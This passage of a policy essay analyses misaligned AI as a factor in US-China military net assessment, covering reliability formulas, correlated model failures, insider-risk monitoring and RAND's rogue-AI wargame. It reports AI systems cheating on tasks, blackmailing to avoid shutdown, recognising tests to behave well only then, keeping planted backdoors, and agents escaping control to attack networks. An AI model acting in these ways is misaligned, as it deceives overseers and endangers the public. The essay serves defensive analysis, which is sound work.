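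Analysts can check this by asking whether an assumed aim predicts the system's behaviour better than a simpler explanation does. For most of the agents in the 2026 incidents, "it is trying to complete its test" predicts nearly everything, and "it wants to be free of its developers" adds very little. An analyst who had entered those agents as third actors would have expected them to fight for survival, which the published accounts mostly don't show. The check is harder to apply to a system that hides its aims well, since its behaviour would fit the innocent explanation for as long as that suited it.

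### Can anyone assess a superintelligence?

Fearon, whose bargaining theory underlies much of this discussion, is doubtful about the most powerful version of the third actor. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" "more of a placeholder than a definition". He compares some debates about AGI to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. For example, if an AGI might break into a country's nuclear command system, the country can disconnect that system from outside networks. But someone can then suppose that the AGI brainwashes or blackmails the staff, and Fearon admits he doesn't know what anyone could do about that.

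If a misaligned AI is assumed to be able to do anything, it cannot be compared with other actors. The assumption also gives no guidance, because every policy would fail except stopping all research that could produce such an AI, everywhere. Fearon suggests asking what a superintelligence could not do. It could not break the laws of physics. If a general privately tossed a coin to choose between two lines of attack, the AI could not know the result before the order went out. It would also struggle to predict events that depend on a vast number of interactions it cannot observe, such as whether a particular war will escalate.

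These limits are loose, but they give a net assessor a starting point. With them and Brundage's accounts of chips, the assessor can state the most that an AI of a given size could do, even when nobody can predict what it will do. Fearon doesn't apply the limits to a rogue AI. He goes through the five problems from RAND and says he has no "considered views" on the one about artificial entities. His doubts about AGI's military effects are mainly about what one state could do to another with it.

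Even a well-defined AI might be too strong for the bargaining model to be useful. Goldstein excludes such systems from the start, remarking that strategic models don't apply to people who step on anthills. A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, an online introduction to the paper, used the same comparison to object, suggesting that learning to negotiate with humans would solve only a small part of the ants' problem.

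In the formula, as the AI gets stronger, its chance of winning approaches 1 and the damage it expects from fighting shrinks. If it wins 99 percent of the time and war destroys 0.1 percent of the resources, a deal that both sides prefer to war still exists, but it leaves people with at most 1.1 percent of the resources. Reaching a deal then makes little difference to them.

At the other extreme, a system much weaker than people may be a nuisance, but operators can shut it down without bargaining. The third-actor model is therefore useful only for an AI that is strong enough to hold out against governments and weak enough to need something from them. No system was in that range by the end of the incidents of July 2026. If AI capabilities keep growing quickly, one might pass through it in a few years or less. That is a short time for net assessment, so analysts would have to revise their estimates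 every few months.

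## Can misalignment be counted as unreliability in each side's own forces?

Most AI systems are too weak to hold out against a government, and they still belong to somebody. If some of Blue's systems do something other than what their commanders want, an analyst can count Blue's forces as worth less than they appear. The reliability model applies this discount to both sides. The analyst has to describe only how often each side's systems go wrong and how much damage they then do, not a rogue AI's aims or resources.

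### Strength on paper

Net assessors have long made discounts of this kind. Marshall (1966), in *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, called tables of troops and weapons an evasion of the problem, because they show nothing about how one force would fare against another. In 1940 Germany quickly beat French and British forces about as large and well equipped as its own. Marshall wanted estimates to allow for "the usual amount of human error, misguided doctrine, and stodgy planning", and for military bureaucracies that spend much of peacetime looking after their own survival.

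Sometimes the discount is a simple multiplication. The CIA (1982) had a Soviet source whose tank company counted as "ready" once it had crews for 70 percent of its tanks. An analyst who knew this could multiply the company's tank count by 0.7.

Usually the discount is harder to estimate. O'Brien, in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, concludes that experts "grossly overestimated" Russia's forces before the 2022 invasion. He had argued early in the war that the experts fixated on weapons and doctrine and neglected logistics, leadership and morale. War on the Rocks' *Strange Debacle* (2022) rejects much of that criticism, but it too describes corruption and falsified reports in the Russian forces, and a war plan that ignored Russia's own doctrine.

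The misaligned spare-parts program would also produce falsified reports. An analyst can apply the same discount whether an officer or a program inflates the readiness figures, because the aircraft don't fly in either case.

### How misalignment differs from a breakdown

Armies are used to weapons that sometimes fail. In 1991 a software error in an American Patriot battery let through an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI alignment and national security, cites these cases and argues that misalignment is a different problem from this kind of unreliability.

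Testing may not reveal misalignment. Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end. In a war, an enemy would try to create unfamiliar conditions of this kind.

A misaligned system's errors also tend to add up. An unreliable logistics program occasionally wastes some fuel, but a misaligned one keeps pushing towards the same wrong outcome and may resist correction.

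Greater capability can reduce the harm from unreliability but increase the harm from misalignment, and this is the difference between them that matters most for a military balance. For example, improving a targeting system helps if it is merely inaccurate, but if it has learned to pick the wrong targets, the same improvements let it hit more of them.

More capable models are not necessarily misaligned more often. CNAS reports that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were unusually prone to cheating on their tasks. Later models from both companies were more capable but misbehaved less. CNAS also accepts that some well-known experiments, in which models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down, were contrived. The frequency of faults and the damage from each fault can therefore move in opposite directions, so an analyst should estimate them separately.

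### Blue's 100 units and Red's 80

Suppose 10 percent of Blue's 100 AI-run units are faulty and 5 percent of Red's 80 are, so Blue has 10 faulty units and Red has 4. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that a sound unit is worth the same on either side.

| What the faulty units do | Blue | Red | Neither side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally after all | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Stop | 90 | 76 | 0 |
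| Act against their owner | 80 | 72 | 0 |
| Act together | 90 | 76 | 14 |

If the faulty units stop, each side loses only those units. If they act against their owner, each faulty unit also ties up one sound unit, so the loss doubles. Blue's lead shrinks from 20 units to 14 in the first case and to 8 in the second.

More generally, let N be the number of units a side has, f the faulty share, and h the number of sound units that each faulty one puts out of action. The side's usable strength is

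N × (1 − f × (1 + h)).

When h is 0, the faulty units simply stop. Blue's lead disappears when h reaches about 2.3, which isn't a high figure for a system that operates inside Blue's networks and has access to its codes and supply records.

Under the formula, an upgrade can also reduce a side's usable strength. Suppose Blue improves its systems so that each unit is worth 1.2 of the old ones. The faulty share stays at 10 percent, but each faulty unit now puts three sound ones out of action instead of one. Blue's nominal strength rises from 100 to 120, while its usable strength falls from 80 to 72. The upgrade increases usable strength only if it also brings the faulty share below about 8.3 percent.

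The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which CNAS quotes, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This could be right if f and h are both small. But researchers have done little work on how military settings affect a model's tendency to misbehave, so the claim doesn't rest on measurements of f or h.

In the table's bottom row, the faulty units of both sides work together, and 14 units answer to neither Blue nor Red. Discounting each side's forces is no longer enough, because the balance also depends on what those 14 do next. If they helped Red, the two sides would be level at 90 each. If they helped Blue, Blue would lead by 104 to 76. The analyst therefore needs a third-actor model and the information it requires, including the units' aims and whether they can keep an agreement.

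### Misaligned models as insiders

Many of the AI systems that armed forces now use handle documents, code and plans, and a faulty one is more like an unreliable employee than a broken weapon. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the US government treat it like such an employee. Mark Beall, who distinguished the two AI races, is a co-author. According to the paper, models already run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, has reached more than 1.3 million users.

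American officials define an insider threat as the danger that someone with authorised access will use it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. The definition suits AI well because it doesn't require bad intent. An official can act against a model that leaks files or disables its monitoring without first deciding whether software has motives. However, most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes that watch for human insiders may not cover models.

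Pistillo and colleagues recommend adapting those programmes in three ways:

- Agencies should test each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, to see whether it would misuse the access it has there.
- They should monitor it continuously once it is in use, and block and report misaligned actions.
- They should add controls that limit the damage from a model that gets past both the tests and the monitoring.

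They also want agencies to define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access. Reliability would become a "continuously validated operational condition" instead of something officials decide once, when they buy the system. Continuous monitoring would also give net assessors the long series of figures they lack for a rogue AI.

The proposal relies mostly on laboratory experiments, which Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge may not predict how models behave in use. They overstate their case when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Moscow over two decades, did enormous damage, but his colleagues didn't share his disposition to betray the bureau. If a thousand offices each run a copy of the same model, the copies would in effect share any such disposition.

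### One fault in many machines

A common-mode failure occurs when a single cause makes many systems fail at once. The table of Blue's and Red's units gave only totals, which don't show how much depends on whether faults are independent.

If each of Blue's 100 units has an independent 10 percent chance of being faulty, the number of faulty units will average 10 and nearly always fall between 4 and 16. If all 100 units run the same model, and there is a 10 percent chance that conditions in the war set off a hidden fault in it, the average is still 10. But Blue will then have either 100 working units or none, rather than the 90 shown in the table.

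Real forces would fall somewhere between these extremes. The usual spread around the average, the standard deviation, is

√(N × f × (1 − f) × (1 + (N − 1) × r)),

where r is the correlation between the faults of any two units. With no correlation, the spread for Blue is 3 units. A correlation of only 0.2 raises it to almost 14.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote software to decide whether to launch an interceptor at incoming missiles. They had AI coding agents write the programs in three programming languages, using models from several American companies and the Chinese Qwen family. They then ran each of the 48 programs that passed a screening test on the same million simulated cases.

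More than half of the programs made no errors at all. But at least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their faults had been independent. Groups of programs failed on exactly the same inputs even though tools from different companies had written them in different languages. Many had made the same geometry mistake, using the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

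Redundancy still reduced failures on average, from 387 to 131 per million, when Ron and colleagues let three programs vote on each case. But voting cannot remove an error that two of the three programs share, and the worst trios failed 419 times per million.

Language models show a similar pattern when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Overlapping training data and similar training methods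 are likely causes.

These studies measured mistakes, not misaligned aims, and models that make the same mistakes in geometry might not share a tendency to deceive their operators. The Hugging Face attack is a closer parallel to misalignment, and most of the agents there joined in but some refused, even though they were built on the same technology.

CNAS warns that a model family that dominated national security work could become a "single point of failure", and suggests that agencies buy from at least two independent developers. The voting results support this advice. But according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the number of providers can overstate how diverse a set of models is. CNAS also wants agencies to use one company's model to check another's, which works only if their errors differ. Kim and colleagues found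 that a model grading weaker ones tends to rate them too highly, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

The two sides can also share faults. If Red's spies steal the weights of Blue's model, Red gets the model's faults too. Red could retrain the model, but that might not remove them. Anthropic researchers deliberately planted hidden behaviour in models and found that it survived standard safety training.

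| Outcome | Separate models | Red runs a copy of Blue's model |
|---|---|---|
| Both forces work | 85.5% | 90% |
| Only Blue's force works | 4.5% | 0% |
| Only Red's force works | 9.5% | 0% |
| Neither force works | 0.5% | 10% |

The right-hand column assumes that the same conditions would trigger the fault on both sides. By a two-sided measure, the theft is almost a benefit to Blue, because Blue no longer risks facing a working Red force with no working force of its own. But the theft has also made a joint failure twenty times as likely. That might be tolerable if the systems merely stopped, but if they kept running and acted together, nobody would control the 180 units.

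### Why Red's failures may not help Blue

An analyst who finds that Red's systems are less reliable than they look will normally record an advantage for Blue. CNAS encourages this reading when it predicts that "the decisive edge" will go to whoever can field systems they can rely on. The reading will often be correct, because Blue does not have to shoot down a Red drone that crashes on its own.

Suppose Red's faulty share rises from 5 to 25 percent, so that 20 of its 80 units are faulty. If those units stop, Blue's lead grows from 90 against 76 to 90 against 60. But if they escape Red's control and keep operating, the number of units outside Blue's control stays at 90, because the units under Red's command fall from 76 to 60 while those that nobody commands rise from 14 to 30. Threatening Red's government or negotiating a ceasefire with it would have no effect on those 30.

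Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a similar argument in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He pointed out that deterrence discourages attacks but doesn't prevent accidents, so military superiority doesn't protect a country from its rival's mistakes. He warned that AI systems that other countries accidentally release "could become as much our problem as theirs". He also expected new technology to spread quickly to states with lower safety standards, which means Blue's progress could later increase the danger from Red's accidents.

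The danger to Blue from a Red failure depends mostly on how far the failure can spread. An armed robot that turns on its own crew will run out of fuel, and the damage will probably stay in Red's territory. A hacking agent can cross a border in seconds, as the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal showed. An analyst should therefore divide Red's expected faults into those that would stop a system, those that would harm only Red, and those that could spread, and count only the first two as gains for Blue.

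This also affects what a government does with the assessment. Net assessors learned from the Soviet air-defence case to look for a rival's wasteful habits and encourage them. If Red were rushing unreliable AI into its forces, the same approach would mean provoking it to rush more. That would be a sensible way to weaken Red if the systems were likely to break down, but reckless if they were likely to escape.

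### Measuring systems that recognise a test

All of these calculations depend on the share of systems that are faulty. Testing is the obvious way to estimate that share, but a model that can detect a test may behave differently during it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models had to judge whether each of 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions came from a test or from ordinary work. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like about 89 percent of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

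The effect on an assessment could be large. Let a be the chance that a model recognises a test, and assume that it then behaves perfectly. A tester will measure a faulty share of only

(1 − a) × f.

If Blue's model recognises 80 percent of tests and its true faulty share is 10 percent, the measured share is 2 percent. If Red's less capable model recognises 20 percent of tests and its true faulty share is 5 percent, the measured share is 4 percent. Blue's faulty share would appear to be half of Red's when it is actually twice as large. The greater capability of Blue's model would have increased both the measurement error and the damage.

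That assumption may be too pessimistic. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, showed signs of suspecting a test over 80 percent of the time in some evaluations, according to CNAS. When researchers suppressed the parts of the network associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of several openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers. It also cites a study in which both the direction and the size of test awareness's effect varied between models.

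A model may also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested, because it expects no real consequences. Mythos 5 did this when it mistook the real internet for a simulation. Armed forces train in simulators and exercises, so a military system might mistake a real war for one of them. Tests would then overstate the share of a force that would be faulty in ordinary use, and still fail to show when the system would behave worst.

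Uncertainty about the effect makes measurement harder. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

One possible remedy is to look inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes researchers training a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. Another remedy is to rely less on tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing outside experts inside AI companies to examine internal records and interview alignment researchers. CNAS recommends exercises in which people play a misaligned model, with the access it would have, and try to get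 past the safeguards. These exercises help estimate h, the damage a faulty system could do, but not f, and a model can't distort the result by behaving well.

Blue can use all of these methods on its own systems if its suppliers cooperate, but it has much less evidence about Red's. It can test the models that Chinese companies publish, but Red's forces may use modified versions, and Blue can't read their monitoring records. Its assessment would therefore have to give a range for Red. If the faulty share were between 5 and 20 percent, Red would have between 64 and 76 working units, and Blue would still need to know whether the other 4 to 16 had stopped.

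## What happened when officials played out a crisis caused by a rogue AI?

In a real crisis caused by a rogue AI, officials would probably see the damage before they knew its cause, and might have to act on a guess. Models of such a conflict usually assume that governments know they are facing a rogue AI, but RAND built an exercise called Robot Insurgency around this uncertainty.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four runs of the exercise over two months, starting in spring 2025. The participants played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet secretaries and agency heads who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser and led the discussion. An expert briefed the participants on events, and they debated courses of action that their imaginary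 staffs had prepared. Each run took two hours and required no preparation, so RAND could repeat it with different people. RAND's analysts then reviewed the notes to identify the judgments that the participants' advice had depended on.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
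| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those were in the last run. They included former deputy secretaries, political appointees, civil servants and several military officers. In the other three runs, most of the people playing officials were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. But the main reactions appeared in all four runs, so they don't seem peculiar to analysts.

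### Twenty-six deaths and several suspects

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power plants across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks are coming in from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players' options include taking military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents. AI is therefore among the suspects from the start, which might not be true in a real crisis.

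The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspect | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
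|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread further | Necessary partner |

The players considered these responses incompatible, because the United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan to deter China while asking Beijing to cooperate closely against an AI loose in both countries' networks. They concluded that the government needed to be able to identify an attacker quickly.

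Blue and Red could have exactly the same forces in every row of the table, which is awkward for a net assessor. A balance would show how a confrontation with Red might go, but not whether Red was the right country to confront.

### How sure would officials have to be?

A simple calculation shows what officials would gain from knowing who was responsible. Suppose the only suspects are China and a rogue AI, and let q be the probability that it was China. Let A be the harm from confronting China when an AI was responsible, and B the harm from cooperating with China when China was responsible. Confronting China then has an expected harm of (1 − q) × A, and cooperating has an expected harm of q × B. Confrontation is better only if

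q > A / (A + B).

Suppose that wrongly confronting China would do 30 units of harm and wrongly cooperating with it would do 10. Officials should then confront China only if they are more than 75 percent sure that it was responsible. If they are 60 percent sure, confrontation has an expected harm of 12 and cooperation has an expected harm of 6, so they should cooperate even though they think China probably attacked them.

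A certain answer would eliminate the remaining 6, so waiting for one makes sense if the delay does less harm than that. But delay could do a lot of harm, because agents that are copying themselves get harder to remove every day, and if China was behind the attack, it could use the time to prepare another.

In every run, the players wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. They said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. This uncertainty is dangerous because it makes waiting feel intolerable even though it also makes confronting China risky.

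The officials looked for measures that would be right whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, especially command and communications. They also suggested isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised and preparing plans to disable dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

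Such measures give investigators more time by making it less dangerous to wait. But they are less neutral than the label suggests. Beijing might see a sudden effort to protect American military communications as preparation for war. A compromised data centre might also be in another country, whose government would have to agree to isolate it.

The players may also have exaggerated how incompatible their responses were. They wanted a back channel to Beijing to discuss a rogue AI, and ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. Governments have combined threats and talks before. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington put its nuclear forces on high alert while Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged letters. The two aims conflict more sharply when deterrence means a large mobilisation against China, or when cooperation means letting Chinese engineers see how American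 networks are failing. An official who still suspected China would find it hard to approve that access.

### Who made it, who controls it, and did anyone intend this?

A rogue AI could be Chinese, so "China" and "a rogue AI" are not mutually exclusive explanations. The players partly recognised this. They wanted a way to find the agents' origin or owner and to tell whether an attack was deliberate or accidental.

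Suppose a Chinese laboratory built the agents and then lost control of them. China would be responsible for the deaths in Los Angeles, but Chinese leaders would not have ordered them, and the laboratory's engineers might be the people best able to stop the agents. Washington would want to punish China but would also need China's help more than any other country's. If the agents ran on a stolen American model, evidence about who built the model would point to the United States, but evidence about who launched the attack might not. An investigator therefore has to establish separately who built a system, who controls it now and who intended what it did.

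The 2026 incidents suggest that a week is a short time to identify the AI agents behind an attack. OpenAI took longer than that to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack, even with access to its own records. A government under attack by agents from a foreign laboratory would depend on that laboratory to search its records and report honestly what it found, perhaps while the two countries were preparing for war.

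The exercise may overstate how hard it is to discover an AI's motives, though, since the Hugging Face agents' written reasoning and messages revealed much of what they were trying to do. But agents running on computers that their developer couldn't reach might leave no such records.

Attribution can be slow even when a government is responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players faced a Chinese influence campaign that exploited American anger about AI and escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Across seven games, they struggled to identify the source and choose a response in time, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. The possibility that an AI nobody controls is responsible makes attribution even harder.

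### What the players wished they had

Many players thought the United States could not cope with an attack like the one in the scenario. They said that if a rogue AI was behind it, an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second turn because the agents had already spread so far. Most of what they asked for would have to be in place before the crisis began.

In every run, the players wanted to shut down the machines and networks most at risk but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. A targeted shutdown would need the cooperation of the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Some players wanted off switches physically built into machines, since a compromised machine might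 ignore a command sent over a network. In two runs, players raised concerns about security and civil rights, because whoever controls such switches would have a lot of power over other people's property.

They also wanted to capture copies of the rogue system and study them quickly. Private companies employ most of the people who can do this, so the government would need its own team or a standing arrangement with AI laboratories. It would also need information from the owners of the affected networks, because it couldn't monitor them by itself.

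When the second turn revealed the rogue agents, the players wanted to attack them but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area and so would cause some of the same damage as the AI. Players thought the government would need rules of engagement for such an opponent. Those rules would have to settle, for example, whether the military may disable a data centre in an allied country.

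In one run, players noticed that most of their plans depended on communications that a rogue AI would probably have compromised. They wanted secure channels that did not rely on the ordinary telephone and internet networks. Players in all four runs wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure such as finance, food supply and health care.

Some of these wishes conflict. In every run, at least some players argued that the country would need AI to defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks, so they wanted plans to develop and deploy defensive systems quickly. But those systems need data centres, which the same groups might be trying to isolate. Defensive systems that used the same model as the attackers might also share its faults.

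Players in two runs disagreed about what ordinary people should do. Some wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Both groups wanted a plan for public messages, but the government could hardly write one without deciding whether to tell people to destroy their robots.

This list is probably the exercise's most reliable result, because even one run can reveal a gap. If former deputy secretaries don't know which systems to disconnect or whom to call, the plan they would need in a crisis either doesn't exist or hasn't reached them.

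### An AI that nobody played

In its exercise, RAND called the rogue AI an agent, but nobody played it. RAND had written both turns in advance, so the AI did the same things in the second turn whatever the players had decided in the first. It could not hide from a shutdown, offer China a deal or leave false evidence that China was to blame. In the terms of the earlier models, RAND treated the AI as a hazard, even though it was a third actor in the story.

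RAND also chose how widely the agents had spread, so the players' pessimism about fighting them partly reflects the scenario they were given. If the agents had been running in only two data centres, the same players might have proposed sending someone to disconnect them. Smith and colleagues say they chose to emphasise loss of control because the risk could be very large, although nobody knows what form it would take.

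Because the AI was silent, players also wanted a psychological analysis of the agents to work out the agents' aims and how to talk to them. The players had to recommend a response within the hour, and the difficulty of knowing a rogue AI's aims made that harder.

A human playing the AI could respond to the other players, but might give it human motives, such as revenge or pride. An AI model could play the part instead. A War on the Rocks article on AI in wargames supports including AI systems but warns that designers must calibrate them first. The model might also imitate the rogue AIs in its training data, in which case designers would learn little about how a real one would behave. Designers could get some of the benefit with less effort by writing several different AIs and checking which of the players' decisions stayed the same against all of them.

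Nobody played China either. The participants said that cooperation with Beijing would be vital against a rogue AI, but nobody was there to refuse, demand something in return or suspect that Washington had released the AI. The exercise therefore shows that Americans in that position wanted to cooperate, but not whether China would have agreed.

### Games about the race itself

Robot Insurgency starts after somebody has lost control of an AI. Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, starts earlier and lets players act out events that might lead to that loss of control. Several teams often reach transformative AI at about the same time. Spying and cyberattacks are common. Technology firms stress safety when they talk to governments, but they usually end up racing each other anyway.

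Safety efforts in Intelligence Rising can also fail because a state that is falling behind starts a conflict. A good safety programme in the leading country doesn't prevent this, and might make it more likely if the trailing state expects the programme to succeed and leave the leader with a powerful AI that works. The danger in Robot Insurgency is different, because there players might mistake an accident for an attack by a rival. The two dangers could reinforce each other, since a government that already expected a desperate rival to strike would be quicker to blame that rival for an unexplained cyberattack.

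*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) describes a newer RAND game, Breakwater, which explores when the United States or China might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other's progress towards AGI. The game is also meant to show how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the two sides' willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

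The danger in RAND's summary of Breakwater is that preventive attacks could lead to armed conflict and catastrophic escalation between the two countries. Loss of control does not appear in the summary, either as a player or as a probability. The detailed rules might still allow for it, but it is not among the questions RAND set out to answer with the game.

That is a reasonable choice for a game about escalation, but it leaves out one possible motive. A state might attack a rival's data centres because it feared losing the race or because it feared that the rival's AI would escape. A state with the first fear would want only the rival to stop, while a state with the second might accept a pause on both sides. If the players in Breakwater can have only the first motive, the game will make some conflicts look harder to settle than they are. The attack could also increase the danger, for example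 by destroying the systems the rival's engineers use to monitor their agents.

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes an earlier game about how national leaders would handle the arrival of AGI and how this would affect relations between states. Its summary also leaves out loss of control. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* does study the subject at length. It draws on 26 games that RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026, with scenarios that include European energy and the Korean peninsula.

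RAND has thus mostly studied the rivalry and the escape of AI in separate games, much as Beall separated his two races. A net assessor would learn more from a game in which Blue and Red teams played each other and either could lose control of an AI without the other knowing. A team that lost control would then have to decide whether to tell the other.

### How much can four runs prove?

There have been no wars with rogue AIs for officials to learn from. Nuclear strategists also have little real data, and War on the Rocks argues that games have been valuable to them for showing how people make judgments under pressure. The 2026 incidents provide some data about AI agents, but they don't show how a cabinet would react to 26 deaths.

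Four runs are very few for measuring how often people would react in a particular way. If only 47 percent of all such groups would ask for cooperation with China against a rogue AI, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that all four groups would ask for it (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). A unanimous result is therefore compatible with a reaction that most groups would not have. Counting the 50 players instead of the four groups doesn't help much, because people in the same room influence each other.

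The groups were not a random sample. RAND invited people whose offices dealt with AI or national security, people who had shown an interest in AI policy, and people whom other participants or its own experts recommended. A real cabinet might include several members who had never considered that an AI could act on its own, and they might take longer to stop blaming China. The analysts also changed the scenario and the courses of action slightly between runs, which probably improved the discussions but makes the runs harder to compare.

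Smith and colleagues report the themes of the discussions but not how many players blamed each suspect or preferred each response, so their main finding is about what the advice depended on. It gives no basis for estimating how likely Washington would be to attack China by mistake.

A game can provide stronger evidence if its designers run it as an experiment. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis games as a randomised trial in early 2023 and described them in *Algorithmic Stability*. The players had at least ten years of experience in national security, and the designers varied how much the players knew about a rival's use of AI. Random assignment makes it possible to separate the effect of that knowledge from differences between the players.

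RAND could test the attribution finding in the same way, by telling half the groups that China was probably responsible and giving the other half no attribution. But it would be hard to recruit enough former senior officials, such as deputy secretaries, to play. If 50 percent of groups chose cooperation under one condition and 80 percent under the other, researchers would need about 39 groups in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With 12 or 13 players in each group, that is nearly a thousand people.

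Exercises with other governments could show whether the reactions are specific to Americans. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members dealing with a simulated crisis involving AI. For a comparison of Blue and Red, it would be more useful to know how Chinese officials would respond to an unexplained attack on Shanghai, and whether they would suspect the United States first.

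Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again and may give players a way to trace the attack quickly. If those players still moved to confront China after learning that an AI was responsible, faster attribution would help less than the 2025 players believed.

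## Does a danger to both rivals give them reason to cooperate?

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the American players who blamed a rogue AI for the attack wanted China's help immediately. Governments can rarely improvise such help, so they would have to arrange it beforehand, while still competing, and each would have to tell the other things it would rather keep secret.

Strategists disagree about whether it is worthwhile for rivals to cooperate against the danger of misaligned AI. Some think the United States would be safest if it stayed far ahead of China and dealt with the danger alone. Others think the danger justifies restraint or joint precautions, even between rivals. Still others would rely on threats of sabotage.

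### A lead as protection

The historian Hal Brands, who edited the collection *Geopolitics of AI* (2026), writes that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage", according to a review by Alnajar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, similarly said in a television interview that American laboratories should keep their "substantial lead" because they are "our shield" against foreign AI (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang*, 2026).

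In his case for racing, Leopold Aschenbrenner also treated a lead as protection, because it would allow time for safety work. The argument holds only if Blue keeps its lead and uses some of it to proceed more cautiously.

Mark Leonard, a contributor to Brands's book, doubts that anyone can keep a lead, because he expects AI to become a commodity. Alnajar points out that Brands describes first movers as "eventually overtaken" but applies this only to America's rivals. Theft could end a lead sooner. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage cites a RAND finding that the leading AI companies are years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers. If Red stole Blue's best model, most of Blue's lead could disappear in a day, although Red would still need enough computing power to run the model.

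Brundage also gives reasons to doubt that the leaders would use their lead to be more cautious. When he wrote in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if others did. Companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 outside testing typically lasted days or weeks. These companies compete with each other as well as with China, so an American lead over China would give each of them little time to spare.

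Bessent's shield may well work against foreign systems, since a strong American model could find and repair weaknesses before a Chinese one exploited them. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal were American, so a bigger lead over China would not have stopped them.

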